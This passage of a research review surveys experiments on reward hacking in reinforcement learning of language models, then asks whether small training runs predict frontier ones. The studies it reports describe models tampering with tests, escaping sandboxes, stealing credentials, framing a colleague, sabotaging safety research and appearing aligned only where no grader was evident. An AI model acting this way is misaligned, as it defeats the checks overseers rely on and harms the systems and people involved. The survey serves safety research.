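A later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), came closer to an ordinary frontier run. The team trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Its starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader, and the team found no evidence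 of self-preservation or research sabotage.

The two experiments differ on how far the damage spreads, since the 2025 models did sabotage safety research. As with o3's checkpoints, comparing the later model with its starting point cannot isolate one cause. A better control would be a model trained the same way but with the flaws fixed.

### A planted flaw in Countdown

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, planted a flaw in the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used to study reflection. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, may rewrite both, and earns the reward if the test passes. A separate program, which does not affect the reward, checks whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. Any response that passes the test but fails this check counts as hacking, so the measurement does not depend on another model's judgment.

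When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the game. The team then primed those six with SFT on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted.

After priming, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak during RL. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even though it is about the same size as the two most affected Qwen models and had learned from the same solutions.

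A further test makes it less clear that this is a difference between model families. Khalifa and colleagues primed three 3B models on 2,000 solutions each, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture, though more slowly with the smallest share. That share amounts to 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original set, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The team did not repeat this test on Llama-3.1-8B, which might also hack more with a higher share.

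Priming also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered hacking during RL, changed the problem to one it could solve. The primed Qwen2.5-7B almost always tampered with the test instead. If the primed model learned this method from o4-mini's examples, RL was amplifying a behavior it had picked up by imitation.

Qwen2.5-7B's hacking depended heavily on the hacks in its priming data. When they were removed and the RL was unchanged, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems honestly. Penalizing detected hacks during RL kept the rate below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. Instructions against tampering suppressed hacking faster but damaged honest performance, and the stricter version reduced it to zero.

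### Other models, other flaws

Qwen models are sometimes slow to learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes RL on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly, if at all, which agrees with Khalifa and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B before priming. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed a weak test.

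EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but Qwen had less tendency to do so. A low hacking rate can therefore reflect either low ability or low tendency, and asking the model to hack helps tell them apart. EleutherAI also found Llama models significantly worse at finding exploits on request, which might partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking without priming, but explains less of its behavior after it had seen examples.

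### Attempts to reproduce the wider misbehaviour

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the 2025 Anthropic study with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. With synthetic documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest average, 14.8%, came from an Olmo 7B run that combined documents and hints by accident. That model framed a human colleague for its own benefit in 71% of trials on one test, but its rates on three other tests were between 3% and 10.5%. In the same combined setting, GPT-OSS-120B misbehaved less than its baseline. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original judges, which sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment in small models.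 The stricter scoring could explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it for 24 steps on coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about two exploits. By the end, the runs that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Misbehaviour rose as hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Training on a repaired version of the environment did not produce the same rise, and inoculation prompting prevented the rise in misbehaviour.

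These are good controls, and with five runs per condition, the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests were wrong, so a correct program could not pass them. In most real training environments, honest work earns some reward, so the model has an alternative to hacking.

Before RL, Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model with documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model came to describe hacking more favourably, but after RL it misbehaved more than models that had learned to hack without this preparation. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated view of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour after RL.

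Yudelson and Ivanov report the clearest failure to reproduce the spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without hints or documents. Both models learned to hack, and they also attempted hacks more often in unfamiliar environments. Their scores stayed near zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour based on Anthropic's, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Hacking did not lead to wider misbehaviour even when the prompt condemned it as a sign of a misaligned model and the models learned to ignore that prompt.

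| Team | Models | Information about exploits | Learned to hack | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Hints or documents | Yes | Some, uneven across tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Hints | Yes | Some in the 20B, very little in the 120B |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Documents | No | No hacking to spread |
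| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints | Yes, in most runs | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | None | Yes | Essentially none |

Judging by the table, hints or documents seem to encourage the spread, perhaps by teaching the model to think of hacking as a single, disreputable trait. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, but they favor the explanation that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a new character. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Both models could still develop emergent misalignment, since SFT on insecure code produced it.

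Training a model's character first did not prevent hacking either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B learned to hack in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments despite earlier training meant to give it rules or values.

Yudelson and Ivanov's result conflicts with the 2025 Anthropic study but is closer to the later one, in which the model looked aligned when no grader was evident. The tests that exposed that model offered a reward for serious misconduct, and a small replication without such tests could miss the same problem. Published successes may also be unrepresentative, since a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentions several failed, unpublished attempts to produce the spread through RL before theirs.

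### When a model never finds the flaw

For hacking to grow, some rollouts must try it and do better than the rest. Suppose a share f of rollouts tries an exploit and earns the reward with probability s, while the others earn it with probability p. The average reward is fs + (1 − f)p. An ordinary policy gradient then changes the log-odds of trying the exploit by an amount proportional to

$$f\,(1-f)\,(s-p)$$

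If the exploit always succeeds (s = 1) and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time (p = 0.2), the push toward the exploit is 0.0008 when one rollout in a thousand tries it and 0.072 when one in ten does, or 90 times as strong. Priming and hints encourage hacking by raising f, the share of rollouts that try the exploit. Hard problems also encourage it, because they lower p.

This fits the controlled experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey. In one, the damage from a planted flaw depended on how often the model already produced the output that triggered it and how much reward the model gained by doing so. With one trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. The model never learned to exploit another trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, a 4B model tried to hack the grader early in training, failed and stopped trying, but later succeeded and hacked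 99.9% of the time, so a short run would have ended with the model appearing to behave well.

A small run can also miss a rare exploit, just as it can miss rare reflection. If the model is too weak to carry out the exploit, more rollouts will not help. Finding no hacking in a small run is therefore poor evidence that a larger model would not hack in the same environment.

However, greater capability can have opposing effects. A stronger model may find more exploits, but it also solves more problems without them, which raises p and leaves less to gain from using them. This could help explain why comparisons between frontier models give conflicting results.

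Researchers who plant flaws need hacking to occur, so they have a reason to make it easy. Khalifa and colleagues made the test visible to the model, and EleutherAI disguised clues as specifications and error messages. *Steering RL Training* sets a stricter standard, requiring a flaw that models exploit without any prompting or prior training about hacking. Even then, the researchers choose the flaw knowing that a model has to find it.

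The effects of natural flaws vary more. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies logic problems in which a model should infer a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the rule labels the examples correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with RL often listed the labels instead, in up to 74% of hard problems for one model. They also describe a run in which naturally weak programming tests raised the training reward, but the model did not learn to exploit them, since the share of wrong programs accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

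Training on a deliberately flawed grader can show what a model does when hacking is rewarded, but the measured rate of hacking depends heavily on the flaw. It also depends on the model, and studies have used a narrow range of models. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters.

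## Whether small runs predict large ones

Most controlled experiments on reasoning RL have used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. To explain R1-Zero or a frontier model with one of these results, a researcher has to assume that the same change would have had a similar effect in the larger run. A few teams have tested this kind of assumption directly by fitting a curve to a model's accuracy early in training, then continuing the run to see whether accuracy followed the curve.

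### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues take four types of validity from the social sciences. The examples come from replications and trace studies of reasoning RL.

| Validity | Question | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given limited data? | A large gain measured once on 30 AIME questions |
| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | Crediting RL for language mixing in QwQ, when other training stages also differed |
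| External | Does the effect hold under the recipe of interest? | Using a 1.5B model to explain the length of R1-Zero's responses |
| Construct | Do the change and the measurement match the research question? | Counting "wait" to measure self-correction |

Extra seeds and proper controls can take care of statistical and internal validity, so external validity is the main problem when a small model takes the place of a large one. If ψ′ is the small recipe and ψ the large one, applying a result directly requires

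$$\tau(a, y; \psi') = \tau(a, y; \psi)$$

where τ is the effect of change a on outcome y. The condition concerns the effect of a change, so the two models don't have to behave alike. R1-Zero could write ten times as much as a 1.5B model, and the condition would still hold if removing a term from the loss shortened both models' responses by the same number of tokens. Researchers can also manage with less than equality. If they know how an effect changes with size, they can correct for it, and an explanation may only need the effect to have the same direction and roughly the same importance.

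Small experiments often use a substitute for the treatment as well as for the model, which threatens construct validity. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where teams fine-tune a model on a text several times to estimate how much it would memorize from seeing the text once in pretraining. The repetition makes them overestimate memorization. Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiment has a similar weakness. It used 1,000 solutions, shown just before RL, to represent habits that a base model would pick up over trillions of tokens. RL may amplify a habit learned recently from uniform examples more easily than one learned from scattered examples during pretraining.

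Comparing released models avoids the problem of size but makes it harder to tell what caused a difference between them. For example, newer model families reach a given benchmark score with less compute, but König and colleagues point out that the newer models' training data also resemble the benchmarks more closely. A comparison between finished models cannot separate the effect of that resemblance from the effect of better architecture.

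### What more small runs cannot check

Measuring an effect at several small sizes does not establish that it will hold at a much larger one. Suppose a change to the loss adds 200 tokens to the average response at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B parameters. Those measurements are equally consistent with the effect staying constant at every size and with it disappearing by 100B, and only a larger run can show which is true. König and colleagues therefore treat the phrase "scaling law" as a claim about external validity that needs its own evidence.

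Small runs sometimes predict large ones. One team accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several teams found that their scaling laws held only while the mix of pretraining data stayed the same, and a replication that starts from a different base model changes that mix by default.

A behaviour with a threshold is even harder to predict, because it can't be measured below the threshold. Some thresholds come from the way a test is scored. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The improvement in each step may be gradual, but it looks like a sudden new ability to someone who scores only final answers. Scoring the steps would show the trend and perhaps let them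 extrapolate it.

GRPO's training signal comes from final answers. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 50% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer less than 2% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is 84%. A modest difference between two base models can therefore determine whether RL has anything to learn from. This would help explain why DeepSeek's recipe worked on one 7B model and failed on another. It also means that a small model can fail in zero RL even if it differs from a larger one only in degree.

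### Three uses of a small run

How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher wants from the experiment.

Showing that something *can* happen requires the least evidence, because one well-measured run is enough if the researchers know that the behaviour was absent or rare beforehand. Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model built shortcuts that its pretraining data did not contain. Although the model was small, this refutes the claim that RL can never produce such shortcuts. A run in which a behaviour doesn't appear is much weaker evidence that it can't happen.

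Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how to report a negative result without overstating it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to diagnose faults in GPU training jobs. SFT raised its score on hard problems from 0.309 to 0.828, and 60 further steps of GRPO brought it to 0.830. Before the main run, they committed to reporting such a result as "no detectable gain" at that scale, not as evidence that RL adds nothing. After SFT, the model got the same score on every attempt at most of the problems it had not mastered, which left GRPO little difference between rollouts to learn from. A model with more varied errors might gain more. The study cost $8.69 in compute and used one training seed.

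To test a mechanism, researchers have to change one factor, keep the rest fixed, repeat the training, and measure the intermediate step through which the mechanism is supposed to work. Applying the result to a large run then requires evidence that the same conditions existed there. For GRPO's length bias, outsiders could look for that evidence in the lengths of R1-Zero's right and wrong answers, without training anything. Small runs are often most useful as a source of predictions about large models that others have already trained.

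Forecasting the *size* of an effect is the most demanding kind of prediction. It requires runs at several scales with the same recipe, a formula for how the outcome changes with scale, and a larger run to test the forecast. Few replications of R1-Zero were designed to do this. SimpleRL-Zoo covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, but it changed the prompt, the questions or the penalty between some of them.

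### Forecasting accuracy with ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the most thorough attempt at a forecast, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They worked mainly with an 8B model on mathematics and combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the pass rate R to the compute spent on RL, C, with the formula

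$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with B = 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40, and after 100,000 it is 0.2 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.56. The first 10,000 hours add 20 percentage points, and the next 90,000 add another 16.

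In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, a fit to the first 16,000 hours held up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run suggested a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the ceiling. These tests show that the early part of a run can predict results for the same model at two or three times the compute, but not that an 8B model can predict a larger one. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8B model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout's ceiling could not have been calculated from the formula fitted to the 8B model. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws across model sizes to future work.

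They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of the fit, because including them made the curves unstable. The 27-hour Dr. GRPO run used 216 GPU-hours in total, on older and slower chips. So little training gives almost no information about the ceiling. To show why, the next table compares the curve from the example with one that has a perfect ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint of 20,000 hours.

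| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.6, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 1.0, midpoint 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 216 | 0.2085 | 0.2085 |
| 1,500 | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.867 |

At 216 hours the curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than the noise between seeds. Real small runs are often further along their own curves than this, because with an easy test and a well-prepared model the midpoint can come after a few dozen hours. The Dr. GRPO run did improve its model, but a team that stops early usually doesn't know where on the curve it stopped.

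### Rankings that change with compute

The shape of these curves also affects comparisons between methods. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led early had lower ceilings and fell behind later. Smaller batches did better at first, but larger ones eventually overtook them. Raising the response limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Small replications tend to use small batches and short limits because they are cheaper, and in a short run these settings can also look better than settings that would overtake them in a longer one.

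The effect of one setting can depend on all the others. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, the ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the same 8B model did about as well without the change. The change helped again on Scout. Each result could be correct for its own setup, but a researcher who had only one of them would give the wrong advice for at least one of the others.

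Different ways of averaging the loss or normalizing the advantage mostly changed how quickly a model reached its ceiling and had little effect on the ceiling itself. Dr. GRPO's version of the advantage, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, performed about as well as GRPO's. These details may therefore matter less for final accuracy than disputes over them in small runs suggest, though they could still affect response length.

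### Two formulas that fit equally well

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B_lin sets the slope. This curve has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported gains of this form in training scores for its Muse Spark model.

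They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming, then fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps. Over those steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the sigmoid on several tests and on average. Predictions were generally good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning, and results on single benchmarks were noisier than the average across them.

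The example above shows why doubling the compute is a weak test. A straight line tangent to the sigmoid at 10,000 GPU-hours predicts 0.469 at 20,000 hours, and the sigmoid predicts 0.467. At 100,000 hours the predictions are 0.63 and 0.56, and at a million they are 0.86 and 0.60. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A close fit is therefore no evidence that either formula will hold at much larger amounts of compute.

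Their results also show that a small change in the training data, or a different base model, can reverse RL's effect. Adding 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction in which RL moved Qwen's pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming test. After Qwen and Gemma, an open model family from Google, trained on the same mathematics data, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

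### Effects that depend on model size

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied model size in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters a network of ten variables and the probabilities linking them, then asked for the distribution of one variable. Some questions supplied an observation ("given that V₅ is 1") and some an intervention ("if someone sets V₂ to 0"). Others were counterfactual, about what would have happened under an intervention given what was actually observed.

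When training and test questions were of the same type, RL beat SFT on questions about observations and interventions at 7B and 32B, but did worse on counterfactual questions at every size. At 3B, RL did worse on all three types. Researchers who tested only 3B models would have concluded that SFT is the better method for this task.

RL's effect on the traces also depended on model size. Before training, models of all three sizes tried to work through the calculation step by step, though the 3B model rarely succeeded. After RL, the two larger models still did so, but the 3B model had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only an answer, the opposite of what DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero. The 3B model probably stopped because a step-by-step attempt full of errors earns no more reward than a guess, and a fifth of the reward was for format, which a bare answer can easily satisfy.

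The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because Lu and colleagues trained the SFT models to answer without any reasoning, and the 32B model had only a third as many RL steps as the others. The change in the 3B model's traces doesn't depend on that comparison. But it also doesn't establish a general threshold between 3B and 7B, since Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer responses after RL on Countdown, where it could already find some solutions. Size seems to matter mainly because it affects how often the model succeeds at the task when it reasons.

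*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes training methods that help little, or even hurt, in small runs but help more as compute grows. If frontier developers rely on such methods, small replications that test and reject them will end up with a different recipe.

### How frontier runs differ

A frontier run differs from a typical replication in several ways at once, and experiments suggest that each can change the result.

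| Feature | Typical small replication | Frontier run | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5B to 32B parameters | 671B for R1-Zero, usually undisclosed since | The 3B model stopped reasoning in writing where 7B and 32B models continued |
| Length of RL | Often a few hundred steps | 10,400 steps for R1-Zero | Rare habits may spread late |
| Tasks | Mathematics with one checkable answer | A mixture, including programming and office work | Some added programming changed both response length and pass@k |
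| Tools | None | Running code, editing files, searching | More ways to solve a task, and to exploit its grader |
| SFT before RL | None in zero RL | Often, on long reasoning traces | The model may start with the behaviours in question |
| Rewards | A published rule | Mostly undisclosed | A term for length or language can create or remove a behaviour |

ScaleRL is closer to frontier practice than most academic work, but it still covers only mathematics and some programming, without tools.

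The gap in computing power between small replications and frontier training is very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips for all purposes at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

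The runs may be smaller than those figures suggest. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations. The total includes RL, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

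The Dr. GRPO run took 216 GPU-hours, enough for at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations at the chips' peak rate. That is about 400,000 times less than 10²⁶, but 10²⁶ includes pretraining. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. At the same ratio, RL for a model near Anthropic's limit would still have used about 15,000 times as much compute as the Dr. GRPO run. The ratio is probably higher now, since OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

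Frontier runs use less compute than outsiders had assumed, but that may not make them easier to reproduce at small scale. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributing much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. If he is right, small runs may differ from frontier ones mainly in methods that developers keep secret, and more GPUs would not help an academic group reproduce those methods.

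### Predicting results from pretraining

Pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a base model predicts text (lower is better), might indicate a larger model's ceiling even if small RL runs can't. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss reached higher accuracy after RL. The relationship became more regular as RL compute increased. Loss predicted the same models' performance less well after SFT but before RL. A short RL run may therefore fail to show a difference between two base models that would appear in a longer run.

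Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss alone cannot be enough to gauge a model's capability, because it doesn't depend on RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. These figures don't contradict the regular relationship in the smaller study, because that study held the RL recipe fixed, while the companies changed theirs between models.

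Single abilities are also less predictable than averages. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on some, even while loss falls smoothly. They trained a neural network on the records of open models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. A method that doesn't assume the shape of the curve may also predict behaviours better.

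### Predicting behaviours

The ScaleRL curves and those of Cheng and colleagues predict accuracy. Explaining R1-Zero would require similar curves for response length, reflection or language drift. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these because two models can follow the same accuracy curve while one writes clear English and the other repeats "disclaim" throughout its reasoning traces.

A sigmoid may not suit data on how often a behaviour occurs, because it can only rise or only fall. In Kim and colleagues' Countdown run, shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160 and then declined. A curve fitted to the first half of that run would have predicted the wrong trend for the second.

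Rare habits raise another difficulty. The formula given earlier for a planted exploit should apply to any habit that earns more reward than the alternative. When the habit's share of rollouts, f, is small, the formula implies that f grows at a rate proportional to f². Starting from f₀, the share after time t is then approximately

$$f(t) = \frac{f_0}{1 - t/T}$$

where T is inversely proportional to f₀ and to the habit's advantage in reward. A habit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts reaches only 0.2% halfway to T, and 1% at nine-tenths of T. After that it spreads very quickly, until the approximation breaks down. A run that stopped at the halfway point would show almost nothing, and a habit ten times rarer would take ten times as long to spread. This is a simplified calculation that assumes an ordinary policy gradient and a constant advantage. But it produces a late, sudden rise, like that of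 "wait" in R1-Zero, in a model of any size and without a threshold in capability. Whether a small run shows such a habit could then depend more on the habit's starting rate and the length of training than on the number of parameters.

Researchers could test this without any new training. They could count reflective steps or misused words in the responses from the first half of a ScaleRL run, publish a prediction for the second half, and then check it. Each ScaleRL evaluation produced 16,000 responses, enough to measure a habit that appears in one response out of a thousand. Testing predictions of response length would need a different run, because ScaleRL interrupts overlong reasoning with a sentence saying that time is up.
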